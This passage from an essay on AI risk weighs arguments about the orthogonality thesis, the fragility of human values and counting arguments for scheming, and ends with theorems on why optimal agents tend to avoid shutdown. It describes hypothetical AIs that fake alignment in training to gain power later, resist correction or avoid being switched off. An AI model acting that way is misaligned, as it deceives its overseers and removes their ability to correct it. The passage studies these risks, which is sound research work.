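The same reasoning can, in unusual circumstances, lead an AI to change its goal because the change serves the goal it already has. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that threatens to destroy the paperclip maximizer and every paperclip it finds. If the maximizer agrees to value ecosystems instead, the stronger AI will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips forever. The maximizer accepts because this will result in more paperclips. In Bostrom's example, an AI adopts keeping its word as a final goal and lets others verify this, so that they will trust it enough to make deals.

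Häggström's reply seems to me to answer the charge of inconsistency. A system can be general, in the sense of being good at many things, without being inclined to question its goals. A superintelligence would have to be good at moral reasoning, but it might not have to accept the conclusions, just as a lawyer can make an excellent case for a client without believing it.

The reply works less well for an AI with no definite final goal. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a brilliant paperclip maximizer couldn't recognize a worthier goal, Häggström answered that if it switched, it had never really been a paperclip maximizer. He later admitted this was somewhat circular, because it assumes AIs can have stable final goals. He also suggests that humans change their goals partly because they don't know clearly what they want. An AI that acquired its goals in training might be equally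 unsure, and its goals might change as it thought about them, though not necessarily towards what humans want.

### If there are moral truths

The AI's goals might move in a good direction if there were objective moral truths for it to discover. Häggström points out that a superintelligence would end up acting on them only if three things were true:

- There is an objectively true morality.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what it is.
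- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what it is will act on it.

Philosophers dispute all three claims, and Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If someone gave the first claim a probability of 60%, and each later claim 60% assuming the earlier ones were true, the probability of all three being true would be only about 22%.

Bostrom's reply draws on David Hume, who thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. On that view, an AI could know everything about morality and still care only about paperclips. But Bostrom doesn't think the orthogonality thesis depends on Hume. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an AI might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or might be highly intelligent without ever forming them.

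Bostrom illustrates this with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild headache on a Wednesday. Parfit calls this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be excellent at making plans. Similarly, a superintelligence could lack whatever ability it takes to appreciate moral truths and still be extremely good at engineering and strategy.

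A critic can object that an AI unmoved by morality doesn't meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires greatly exceeding humans in virtually all domains, surely including ethics. If fully understanding a moral truth means being moved by it, such an AI is worse at ethics than many people are. But a machine that was superhuman at everything except appreciating morality could still be too powerful for people to control, whether or not we called it superintelligent.

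Even an AI that discovered moral truth and followed it might not do what humans want. Suppose the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible. Häggström recounts an example from Bostrom's 2014 book in which an AI following this morality turns matter into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so the AI would turn their atoms into hedonium too. Bostrom suggests letting the AI have almost the whole universe and keeping the Milky Way for humans. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't endorse that view.

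Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but thinks nobody should give it a probability of zero or one. He concludes that it lowers the risk from AI without eliminating it, and he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at roughly 10%. This is enough to defend his claim that superintelligence poses a risk, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would probably not do what people want.

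There are also possibilities between fixed goals and one true morality. Following a suggestion from the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, Häggström imagines an AI's goal moving through the space of goals as the AI reflects, until it settles. The goal could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if the Tall Order is right. There might also be a moderate number of stable points, toward which nearby goals move.

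If an AI's goals can change on reflection, we need to count the starting goals that lead to an acceptable one. Suppose there are a million possible goals and only one is acceptable. If goals never change, the acceptable share is one in a million. If 200,000 of the others would turn into the acceptable one on reflection, about 20% of starting goals lead to a good result. But the stable goals, those that no longer change on reflection, could all be terrible, in which case even an AI that started with the right goal would lose it. Nobody knows what these stable goals are or whether they exist, so most estimates treat the goal as fixed.

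### Human values have no short description

If almost any goal is possible, the next question is how many of those goals humans could accept. People who think there are few usually argue that human values are complex and fragile.

Arbital's *Complexity of value* claims that human values are complex in the sense that, if someone wrote an AI's goal by hand and gave the AI no further information about humans, the goal would have to contain a lot of information to have acceptable results. It illustrates this with the philosopher William Frankena's 18-entry list of things that many people seem to value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, love and friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation.

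Something people want as a means to another item on the list may still belong there, because they may also want it for its own sake. For example, freedom usually makes people happier, so a weak AI that aimed only at happiness might also promote freedom, since it could make only small changes. A powerful one would look for whatever produced the most happiness, and might decide on a huge number of brains kept permanently at maximum pleasure. If you think something is missing from that world, you don't value freedom only because it makes people happy.

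Explaining "worthwhile happiness" is also hard. On Arbital's account, an AI might first propose filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. When someone objects, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after another objection, a person living in a simulation. The AI learns something from each objection that it couldn't have worked out from the previous ones.

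These examples make a short description seem unlikely, but they don't rule one out. Arbital adds an argument about random strings. Most 1,000-byte strings can't be compressed much by any method, and Arbital states that fewer than 1 in 1,024 can be compressed to 990 bytes. That bound is true but much looser than it needs to be. Saving 10 bytes saves 80 bits, so only about 1 in 10^24 strings can be compressed that far.

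However, human values aren't a random string, and a long list can have a simple explanation that people haven't found yet. The first million digits of pi look random, but a short program produces all of them. The properties of the chemical elements looked like separate facts until physicists explained most of them in terms of electrons and nuclei. Utilitarians still hope to do something similar for ethics. So far the attempts have not persuaded most people. Arbital cites one by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who tried to reduce all human value to compressing sensory information, as a warning.

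Human values might have a very short description that would be useless in practice. Arbital describes a tiny program that simulates the evolution of a hundred billion intelligent species, then picks out one that resembles humanity. The usual mathematical definition measures complexity by program length, so human values could technically be simple. But running the program would take an impractical amount of computation, and the simulated species might suffer. The claim that human values are complex therefore has to mean that no short description works with methods people could use.

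Yudkowsky's 2011 paper *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* is partly a response to people who propose a simple solution as soon as they hear about the problem. He thinks the problem is solvable, though not simply, and recommends that an AI learn human values in detail and use them as the starting point for further reflection. The complexity of human values is therefore a stronger argument against writing a goal in a few lines of code than against building an AI that learns from people.

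### Leaving out one component

Complexity would matter less if a rough approximation to human values were good enough. Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that it often wouldn't be. He imagines an AI with almost all human values but not our dislike of repetition. It might find the best experience and replay it forever. Another AI might want people to feel that they had made discoveries and found love, without caring whether they had. A third might make real discoveries but place no value on consciousness, so nobody would be there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure this last case is possible.

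The difference between a robust and a fragile value system is roughly the difference between adding and multiplying. Suppose a future has 20 valuable features, each scored from 0 to 1. If 19 are perfect and one is missing, their average is

(19 × 1 + 0) / 20 = 0.95,

but their product is 0. Even if nothing is missing and every feature scores 0.9, the average is 0.9 while the product is 0.9^20, or about 0.12. Arbital's version is that an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte description of value might achieve 0% of the possible value, not 95%.

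Real human values are probably somewhere in between. Losing all consciousness seems to leave a future with no value. Losing a sense of humour would be sad, but most people would still prefer that future to an empty universe. Yudkowsky says that not every such loss would destroy all value, but that more than one of them would do so on its own.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers doubted that boredom was a good example. They argued that an AI that never tried anything new would miss better ways to achieve its goals, so any intelligent system might develop something like boredom. Yudkowsky answers that an AI would explore only as much as was useful. Suppose it can choose among 1,000 activities and has a million turns. If it tries each activity once and then repeats the best one, it spends 99.9% of its time on that one. A changing world would give it reasons to keep exploring, but it still wouldn't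 value novelty for its own sake, as people do.

Others object that it is narrow-minded to insist on human values, since a galaxy of strange beings with their own interests might be wonderful. Yudkowsky would also welcome such a galaxy, but he thinks that the wish for a varied and surprising universe is itself a human value, and that an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would have no reason to create such a universe.

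His examples all involve a very powerful AI that pursues its goal as far as it can. The harm from a goal that is almost right depends on how strongly the AI optimizes for it.

### How small the fraction is

Complexity and fragility together suggest a simple calculation. Describe each possible goal by k independent yes-or-no choices, such as whether it includes a dislike of repetition. There are 2^k possible goals. If humans could accept only one combination, and every combination counts equally, the acceptable share is

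μ(A) = 2^(−k).

For k = 10 the share is 1 in 1,024. For k = 100 it is about 1 in 10^30.

LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* argues that human values have a long description, so a random AGI is very unlikely to maximize them. But if each exact goal counts once, all are equally rare, so a random AGI is also very unlikely to have any other particular goal, such as making paperclips. Whether most AIs would be unacceptable depends on how many goals would be good enough, and the rarity of one exact goal doesn't establish that there are few.

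If people could accept a goal with up to m wrong choices, the share becomes

μ(A) = [C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, m)] / 2^k,

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the k choices are wrong. With k = 100, it grows quickly:

| Wrong choices people could accept | Acceptable share of goals |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 in 1.3 × 10^30 |
| 10 | 1 in 6.5 × 10^16 |
| 25 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 40 | 1 in 35 |
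| 50 | 54% |

All of these goals are equally complex, so the difference comes entirely from fragility. A random goal gets about half the choices right, so if half were enough, most goals would be acceptable, however complex human values were.

Some choices probably matter much more than others. If exactly j of them are essential and people could live with any answer to the rest, the share of acceptable goals is 2^(−j), whatever k is. For example, if only ten of a million choices were essential, 1 in 1,024 goals would be acceptable. Defenders of the argument therefore need many essential components, and Yudkowsky's post describes only three in any detail.

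The formula also assumes that the choices are independent. *Counting arguments and AI*, a blog post, criticizes similar calculations about evolution that treat every protein and body part as unrelated. Hands and feet have much the same bones in a different arrangement, and the proteins people use to see red and green are about 96% similar. Values may be related too. An AI that cares about people's happiness might well care about their health. If 100 choices fall into ten groups, and the choices in each group are always right or wrong together, there are only 2^10 possible goals, and the acceptable share rises from 1 in 10^30 to 1 in 1,024.

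### Values, obedience and tolerable outcomes

So far the calculation has used the most demanding sense of "aligned", in which an AI shares human values. The less demanding senses probably require fewer essential choices. The numbers of choices in this table are invented, to show how much the answer could change:

| What "aligned" means | What the goal has to get right | Essential choices | Share |
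| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shares human values | Everything people care about for its own sake | 100 | 1 in 1.3 × 10^30 |
| Obeys instructions | Whom to obey, what they mean, and when to stop | 30 | 1 in 1.1 billion |
| Produces tolerable outcomes | Leaving people safe, reasonably free and with enough resources | 20 | 1 in a million |

Obedience may have a short description because it can refer to people without describing everything they value. If V is human values and H is what an AI already knows about humans, then K(V | H) is the length of the shortest description of V for a machine that already has H. This can be far smaller than K(V), the length for a machine that knows nothing about people. Similarly, "the book on my desk" is a short description of a long book, but only for someone who can see the desk. Arbital explicitly limits its claim about complexity to goals that don't refer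 to humans in this way.

Even so, obedience may not be simple. Arbital says that nobody yet knows a simple rule for working out people's true values from observations of them, or even for working out a good goal for an AI that carries out limited tasks. A commenter on the page asks how to get an AI to paint all the cars pink without filling galaxies with pink cars. An obedient AI would have to know which side effects its operator would mind, which could require much of the detail about human values that obedience was supposed to avoid. It would also have to let people correct it. An AI with almost any other final goal has an instrumental reason to resist correction, so obedience can't just be added to an unrelated goal.

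An AI that successfully promoted human values in full would produce outcomes people could live with. Many other goals would too, perhaps including those of an AI that cares mostly about mathematics but is firmly committed to leaving Earth alone. Goals with tolerable outcomes therefore make up at least as large a share of possible goals as goals that fully match human values.

The fragility argument is less persuasive here, because Yudkowsky's post is about whether the distant future would contain anything of worth. An AI could waste almost every galaxy and still leave the people on Earth safe and free. Instrumental convergence may mean that a goal is tolerable only if it includes something that protects people, but specifying that protection might take far less detail than a full account of what makes life good.

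No one has measured k for any of the three senses. That would require an agreed way to divide goals into independent choices and a way to tell which combinations people could accept. If we treated each of the 18 entries on Frankena's list as one essential choice, the share would be 1 in 262,144. Some entries overlap, which would make the true k smaller, but others, such as "just distribution", involve many further choices, which would make it larger. The claim that only a tiny fraction of possible AIs would want what humans want is therefore an estimate based on argument. It is most plausible if wanting what humans want means sharing human values in detail, and much less certain if it means leaving people with a world they could live in.

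## Whether counting possible goals gives a probability

Suppose humans could accept only a tiny share of possible goals. We need one more step to conclude that an AI somebody builds will probably have an unacceptable goal. That step is usually a counting argument, an inference from "there are far more Xs than Ys" to "we should expect an X".

This kind of inference works for a lottery. If one ticket in a million wins, yours will almost certainly lose, because every ticket has the same chance. The inference fails for a biased coin, an example from a comment on Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). If 1,000 flips give 600 heads, nearly every number between 0 and 1 is a bad estimate of the coin's chance of landing heads. The range from 0.57 to 0.63 covers only 6% of the possible values, so μ(A) is 0.06. But if every value was equally likely before the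 flips, the probability p(A) that the true value is in that range is about 0.95.

Training gives an AI far more data than 1,000 coin flips. The dispute over counting arguments is about whether that data narrows the possible goals to a small set in the same way.

### "Most" depends on a weighting

If there are infinitely many possible goals, even the claim that most of them are bad is unclear, because the share that is bad can depend on the order in which we list them. In the usual order, every second whole number is even. But if we list them as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, only every third number is even, although each whole number still appears exactly once. Similarly, if there are infinitely many acceptable goals and infinitely many unacceptable ones, we can list them so that the acceptable ones make up any share we like.

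The goals on an infinite list also cannot all be equally likely. Their probabilities must add up to one, but the total would be infinite if each goal had the same positive probability and zero if each had probability zero. Any weighting therefore has to give some goals more probability than others.

Equal probabilities are possible over a continuous range, but then the answer depends on what we measure. The best-known example is a cube factory, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen invented. The factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 metres, and we know nothing else about it. How likely is it that the next cube has a side of less than 1 metre? The principle of indifference gives equal probability to possibilities when nothing favours one over another, but we can apply it to three different quantities:

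| Quantity spread evenly | Range | Probability of a side under 1 metre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of a side | 0 to 2 metres | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | 0 to 4 square metres | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 8 cubic metres | 1/8 |

All three rows describe the same cubes, so at most one of the answers can be right, and the principle doesn't tell us which.

Goals have the same problem. Suppose an AI divides its resources between people and paperclips, and people could accept any split that gives them at least half. If people's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the probability that the AI is acceptable is 50%. If instead the ratio of people's share to the paperclips' share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the probability is 99%. If the inverse ratio is equally likely to be anything in the same range, the probability is 1%.

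Defenders of the counting argument can reply that these ranges are artificial, and that every reasonable weighting of all possible goals gives human-friendly ones a tiny share. Even if they are right, a weighting that is reasonable when we know nothing about how an AI was made may stop being reasonable once we know that a company trained it on human writing and rewarded it for being helpful.

### Carlsmith's strict and hazy versions

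In *Scheming AIs*, the AI safety researcher Carlsmith (2023) gives two versions of the argument, both about a narrower claim than the one about all possible AIs. He considers whether an AI might behave well in training largely as a way to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs, and calls such an AI a schemer. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for an AI that is somewhat better than humans, pursues coherent goals and understands its situation, if developers train it with roughly today's methods on varied, long tasks.

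Evidence that schemers are unlikely would not show that aligned AIs are likely, because an AI can have a bad goal without being a schemer. It might pursue the goal openly, or not realize that it is in training. An AI that cares only about its reward on the current task might also pretend to be aligned to get that reward. Carlsmith himself says that scheming is far from the only concern.

Scheming can reduce the number of bad goals that training removes. Suppose there are a million possible goals, and only ten of them directly produce the behaviour that training rewards. If five of those ten are acceptable, then half of the goals that survive training are acceptable, however bad the other 999,990 are. Now suppose the AI understands that it is in training and cares about the distant future. An AI that wants to count sand would then have a reason to behave well, so that its developers don't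 change its goal. If 400,000 unacceptable goals, including this one, would give an AI such a reason, the acceptable share falls to 5 in 400,010.

According to Carlsmith's strict counting argument, an AI that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward in training, but a schemer can get it with almost any long-term goal. More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore get high reward, so we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things being equal.

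This requires a uniform prior over goals, meaning that each goal that gets high reward is equally likely before we look at other evidence. Carlsmith sets out the strict version without endorsing it. He prefers what he calls the hazy version, which starts from the observation that there seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward. He thinks this possibility deserves "substantive weight" unless we have some further account of why training wouldn't select a schemer. He admits that this argument is not especially principled.

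A formula makes the difference clearer. Let N be the number of goals of each kind that get high reward, and w the average probability that training produces any one of them. Then

P(schemer) / P(non-schemer) = (N_schemer / N_non-schemer) × (w_schemer / w_non-schemer).

The strict version sets the last ratio to 1, so if schemers' goals outnumber the others by a million to one, a schemer is almost certain. The hazy version treats the last ratio as unknown. Suppose you are 80% confident that training favours non-schemers strongly enough to outweigh the million, and think there is a 20% chance that it has no preference. Your probability of a schemer should then be about 20%. It would still be about 20% if schemers' goals outnumbered the others by a billion to one and you were still 80% confident that training outweighed this. The size of the count hardly matters, because the 20% comes almost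 entirely from uncertainty about training.

### The same argument applied to overfitting

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that trained neural networks overfit, meaning that they get their training examples right but do badly on new ones. To do well on new examples, a network has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas an overfitting network can do almost anything outside its training data. So there are "more" networks that overfit, and by the logic of the strict version we should expect training to produce one.

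Suppose a network sees the answers to 100 of 1,000 unrelated-looking yes-or-no questions in training. There are 2^900 ways to answer the rest, and only about one in a billion of these gets even 60% right. If training picked at random among the functions that fit the training data, no network would learn anything useful. But networks do learn useful things. Belrose and Pope cite one that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples.

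They blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability. Dice land on each face equally often because people make them that way, so dice give us no reason to expect the same of other things. Indifference also gives silly answers when we divide the possibilities differently. If we spread probability evenly over every orientation of a die, we should expect it to often come to rest on a corner. If we ask only whether something happens, everything has a 50% chance.

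This convincingly refutes the strict version. Belrose and Pope also conclude that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, which needs more support, because refuting a bad argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. To justify a figure that low, they need evidence that training works against schemers, and they briefly suggest two reasons it might. The first is that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to require. The second is that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, but a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape.

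The point about shallow networks is weaker now that models can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The point about small changes in input is more interesting, but networks already learn many sharp distinctions when they matter. For example, adding "not" to an instruction is a small change, but a good model responds very differently.

The AI researcher Alex Turner made a similar criticism in March 2024. He thinks the overfitting and scheming arguments both count the wrong things. Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and some behaviours result from many more parameter settings than others. Suppose a tiny network computes y = a·b·c·x, where a, b and c can each be 0 or 1. It can compute only two functions, y = 0 and y = x, so counting functions suggests a 50% chance of each. But seven of the eight settings give y = 0, so a random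 setting gives y = 0 with a probability of 87.5%.

Turner thinks a better argument would have to estimate how much of the space of parameters leads to scheming, which nobody knows how to do. Until someone does, he says, the counting argument provides roughly zero evidence. Turner was familiar with this kind of reasoning, having proved theorems about what most goals would lead an agent to do.

His conclusion covers language models that developers train to predict text and then adjust lightly with human feedback. He explicitly leaves out AIs that people deliberately train to act autonomously, and he worried about people turning models into agents and giving them large projects. Companies now train and sell agents, so his exception covers much of what people are building.

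### Carlsmith's defence

Carlsmith replied to Belrose and Pope with an example. All you know about Bob is that he went to a restaurant on Saturday, in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Carlsmith thinks you should give a large probability to his having eaten Chinese food. You then learn that the city also has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and that Bob played golf last week. Counting would have misled you about his leisure activities, but that gives you little reason to stop thinking he probably ate Chinese food.

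Carlsmith compares overfitting to the golf example. He thinks someone who knew nothing about neural networks could reasonably have given overfitting a substantial probability, even though that guess would have turned out wrong. He also asks what Belrose and Pope would say about a town of 1,000 people, one of whom is a murderer. If they reject the principle of indifference altogether, they need another explanation for why it seems wrong to be confident that the murderer is one particular resident.

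The example justifies some uncertainty, but Bob's choices of food and leisure are less closely related than overfitting and scheming, which both concern what a network does in situations that differ from its training. If Bob had passed over hundreds of Chinese restaurants in three other cities to eat Mexican food, you would expect him to do it again.

Carlsmith accepts that evidence of this kind could outweigh the count, and says he would find it more interesting than a debate about the principle of indifference. But someone has to identify the property that training prefers and show that schemers lack it. The fact that trained networks behave consistently on old and new examples doesn't show this, because a schemer could be consistent too, pursuing the same goal throughout while only its circumstances change. If the preferred property is simplicity, schemers might even have more of it, since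 their goals can be simpler.

Another commenter accepted that the hazy version was weak but objected to calling it "no evidence". Belrose answered that the phrase is fine when the amount of evidence is negligible. Someone who knows almost nothing about training should give the hazy version more weight than someone with good evidence that training favours honest models.

### Whether there are goals to count

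Some people try to defend indifference by restricting it. The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes that if one quantity explains another, we should spread probability evenly only over the quantity that explains the other. If the cube factory has a dial that sets the length of a side, the length explains the volume, so the answer is 1/2. Likewise, if an AI's goal explains its behaviour, we could be indifferent between goals without being indifferent between behaviours. The comparison with overfitting would then fail, because overfitting is a kind of behaviour.

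Belrose and Pope respond that goals don't explain behaviour in this way. They think a network learns many habits that different contexts trigger, and people say the network is pursuing a goal when that summarizes its behaviour well. Belrose calls this part of the essay a fallback, since anyone who completely rejects the principle of indifference doesn't need it.

They also doubt that training would produce an AI with a separate "goal slot" whose contents could change while the rest of the system stayed the same, like the function U in the simple planner described earlier. A system that could pursue any goal equally well would have to keep a lot of information that was useless for its current goal. Training a whole network for a particular task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts.

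Even a system with an explicit objective may not behave as if it wants to achieve it. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital that asks a language model for N plans for an operation. A second program scores each plan by how likely it is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the hospital uses the plan with the lowest score. They expect that a large N would lead to a plan such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating, which is much stupider than the plan one might fear, blackmailing the hospital into cancelling all surgery. Such a plan would exploit the scoring program's mistakes without involving any strategy to prevent lawsuits.

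That seems right about this system, and it is evidence against scheming. It is less reassuring about alignment in general, because patients wouldn't want a hospital that never operates.

Carlsmith answers that explicit goals plainly explain some human behaviour. A person buys a plane ticket to New York because they want to go there and know the ticket will get them there. An AI that planned as strategically as people do would have goals in a fairly strong sense. A superintelligence under the optimization definition would presumably be such an AI.

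The argument about superintelligence can be made without inner goals, but a defender would then have to count the ways an AI might behave in new situations, as Belrose and Pope did for overfitting. Denying that goals are separate from behaviour makes the strict version of the argument harder to defend, but it doesn't remove the danger.

### Counting programs instead

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger agrees that counting functions is a mistake, but says he never meant to count them. His version counts programs and gives more weight to shorter ones. If a computer reads its program from a tape of random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, the chance that the tape starts with a particular program of n bits is 2^(−n). Being indifferent between the two values of each bit therefore gives a simplicity prior, under which programs are not all equally likely.

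This way of counting doesn't make the false prediction about overfitting. Suppose we count all files of 1,000 bits, and a general rule for addition takes 100 bits while a table of memorized examples takes 600. The rule leaves 900 bits that can be anything, so 2^900 files contain it. The table leaves only 400, so 2^400 files contain it, even if those bits determine how the program answers questions it hasn't seen. Files containing the rule therefore outnumber files containing the table by 2^500 to one. There are many more ways to get the unseen questions wrong than right, but very few files produce each wrong way.

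Another AI safety researcher, Steven Byrnes, argues in a comment on the same essay that counting and simplicity are therefore two ways of making one argument. A list of every possible goal is much longer than a list containing only "helpfulness". Equivalently, specifying an AI that adopts whatever goal the next random bits describe takes less information than specifying one whose goal must be helpfulness.

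Let h be the number of bits it takes to specify the intended goal, and d the number of extra bits it takes to make an AI with an arbitrary goal pretend to be aligned. If the two kinds of AI are otherwise equally complicated, the odds of a schemer against an AI with the intended goal are

2^(h − d) to 1.

Nobody has measured h or d. If h is 30 and d is 20, a schemer is 1,024 times as likely, but if those values are swapped, it is only 1/1,024 as likely.

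Each of them could be small. The intended goal may take few bits to specify for an AI that already knows a lot about people. Byrnes points out that a powerful AGI would already be able to plan and deceive, so it might also need little extra machinery to scheme. Carlsmith thinks the extra thinking that scheming requires probably matters more than the simplicity of a schemer's goal. A schemer has to keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling, which takes more computation. A prior that favours fast programs would therefore make schemers less likely, though Byrnes thinks the effect might be tiny.

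It is also unclear what "simple" should mean. Hubinger uses the length of the code needed to write down an algorithm. Carlsmith complains that discussions are often vague about which kind of simplicity they mean and how training selects for it. Program length also depends on the programming language, as it does in the Legg–Hutter score, and changing h − d by ten bits multiplies or divides the odds by 1,024. Belrose and Pope add that if we choose a language that gives likely hypotheses short descriptions, then "simple" just means "likely", and we can't use our intuitions about simplicity to work out what is likely.

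Belrose's main objection to Hubinger was that training a neural network is nothing like reading programs from a random tape. Hubinger hadn't claimed that it was. He had used the tape to show where the overfitting comparison went wrong, and he said he had no airtight proof that deception is likely. Belrose suggested an existing mathematical model of how large networks learn as a more realistic basis for a counting argument. Hubinger replied that he liked that sort of counting argument, but that it is hard to get from the low-level properties in such models to something like deception. Belrose said he had never seen this done and challenged Hubinger to do it.

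*Counting arguments and AI* uses the simplicity prior against the pessimists. The "No Free Lunch" theorems prove that any two optimization methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. These theorems no longer hold under a simplicity prior, because nearly all the weight is on a small number of simple possibilities. We can therefore find something useful even in an enormous space. This is a good answer to anyone who relies only on the size of the space, but a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, isn't necessarily a good one.

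### Overfitting was a problem people had to solve

Neural networks don't avoid overfitting automatically. One commenter pointed out that researchers worked hard to find methods that prevent it, so the success of modern networks isn't evidence that an early researcher would have been wrong to expect it. Belrose and Pope write that wider networks never generalize worse than narrow ones, but according to a footnote this is true when researchers set the initial parameters and learning rate for each width with a particular method, which also had to be invented.

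Developers might similarly find ways to prevent scheming. But overfitting is easy to detect, because researchers can test the network on examples kept out of the training data. A schemer would do well on such a test if it realized it was being tested. Researchers might therefore have trouble telling which methods worked, and a mistake with a superintelligence might leave them no chance to try again.

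This makes scheming harder to deal with than overfitting, though perhaps not hopeless. Less capable models may scheme clumsily enough for developers to catch them, and what developers learn could apply to more capable ones. How well it applies would depend on whether scheming has the same causes in both.

### Restatements since 2025

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the preferences of a mature AI as "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". According to the book's website, an AI would steer towards something other than what its developers trained it to pursue because there are many ways to perform well in training. This argument is close to Carlsmith's hazy version, but its conclusion is far more confident, and it also covers AIs that acquire a wrong goal without ever pretending.

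*Counting arguments and AI* objects that a probability so close to zero would make sense only if developers were drawing minds at random. The nearest thing to a random draw is an untrained network with random parameters, which produces noise. Developers instead start from existing systems and train them on data that mostly comes from people. The essay compares them to engineers, who can tell whether a particular bridge will stand without considering every possible arrangement of steel and concrete.

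The comparison works best if each new AI differs only slightly from the last and developers can see what has changed. Both conditions could fail for a superintelligence. Human data doesn't guarantee good goals either, and the essay accepts that many values about humans are bad for them. It argues that disaster is avoidable, but the risk could still be substantial.

In a May 2026 LessWrong discussion about how to weight possible goals, the post's author compared choosing a way to describe minds with choosing a map projection. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on some maps, and acceptable goals might similarly look rarer or more common than they are. A critic replied that almost any weighting would give friendly goals a tiny share unless someone built in a lot of specific information. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, because a claim about "almost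 any weighting" requires a way to weight the weightings themselves.

The author then suggested that, of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would give it legs, and most might produce a blob of brain tissue. Mice have legs anyway, because evolution selected for them. The critic held a fairly similar view. He thought a randomly chosen superintelligence had almost no chance of being friendly, but that starting from a model trained on human text might raise the chance to about 20%, and further training to perhaps 50%. He made these numbers up, but they illustrate how training could make a friendly superintelligence far more likely than a count of possible ones would imply.

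### What the argument still needs

Despite these criticisms, the hazy version is still a reason not to assume that an AI has the goal its developers intended. The strict version fails because it assumes that goals are equally likely, without any reason to think that training makes them so. The simplicity version could in principle give a definite probability, but only if someone worked out which goals are simple for a real network.

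Evidence about training could make the hazy version much stronger or much weaker. Suppose there are 2^100 possible goals, and each training example rules out half of those that remain. After 100 examples only one goal is left, and AI companies train their models on far more examples. But an example rules out a goal only if an AI with that goal would have behaved differently. If AIs with a billion different ambitious goals would all behave perfectly throughout training, more examples of good behaviour can't distinguish between those goals.

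It therefore matters when an AI acquires its goal. If it wants roughly the right thing before it understands its training, it may never have a reason to pretend. But rewarding good behaviour might not change the goal of an AI that first acquires a different long-term goal and then works out what its developers are looking for. Experiments could show which goals networks learn when several fit the data, and whether training away bad behaviour changes the goal or only teaches the model to hide it.

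Concluding that a superintelligence would probably not do what people want requires evidence that training produces an unacceptable goal more than half the time. Carlsmith's hazy version of the counting argument supports only "substantive weight", which is a weaker claim. His own estimate of 25% is also well below half, although it covers only schemers and not the other ways an AI could end up with a bad goal.

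## Theorems about random goals and imperfect goals

Some researchers have gone beyond counting goals and proved what an agent with a random goal would tend to do. Others have proved what happens when an AI's goal is close to what people want but leaves something out. These results are about simplified models, so how much they matter for a real superintelligence depends on whether their assumptions hold for it.

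### Random goals and the off switch

The best-known theorems are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). They concern an agent in a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and gets a reward in each one. The paper assumes that there are finitely many states and that the agent always acts in the way that earns the most reward.

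Suppose the agent can end up permanently in any of four states, one of which is being shut down, and it cares only about its long-run average reward. If we draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, each state has a 1/4 chance of having the highest reward, so avoiding shutdown is optimal with probability 3/4. With 1,000 end states, the probability would be 99.9%.

The general theorem doesn't require random rewards. Suppose an agent gets 10 for being shut down and 6, 3 and 1 in the three other end states, so shutdown is its best outcome. There are 24 ways to assign those four rewards to the four states. Shutdown gets the 10 in 6 of them, and another end state gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove that, whatever rewards we start with, shutdown is never best in more of the rearrangements than the other end states combined.

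The proof requires the options the agent keeps by staying on to contain a copy of the options it has if it lets itself be shut down. Swapping the rewards between the original and the copy then turns every goal that favours shutdown into a different goal that favours staying on. Shutdown is easy to copy because it is a single state that the agent can never leave. For other choices, this symmetry can be hard to find, especially if chance affects each option differently.

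The agent also has to be patient. Suppose it must choose between shutdown and a corridor that leads to the other three end states. If it cares only about the next reward, the corridor is equally likely to be better or worse than shutdown, and the probability of staying on falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

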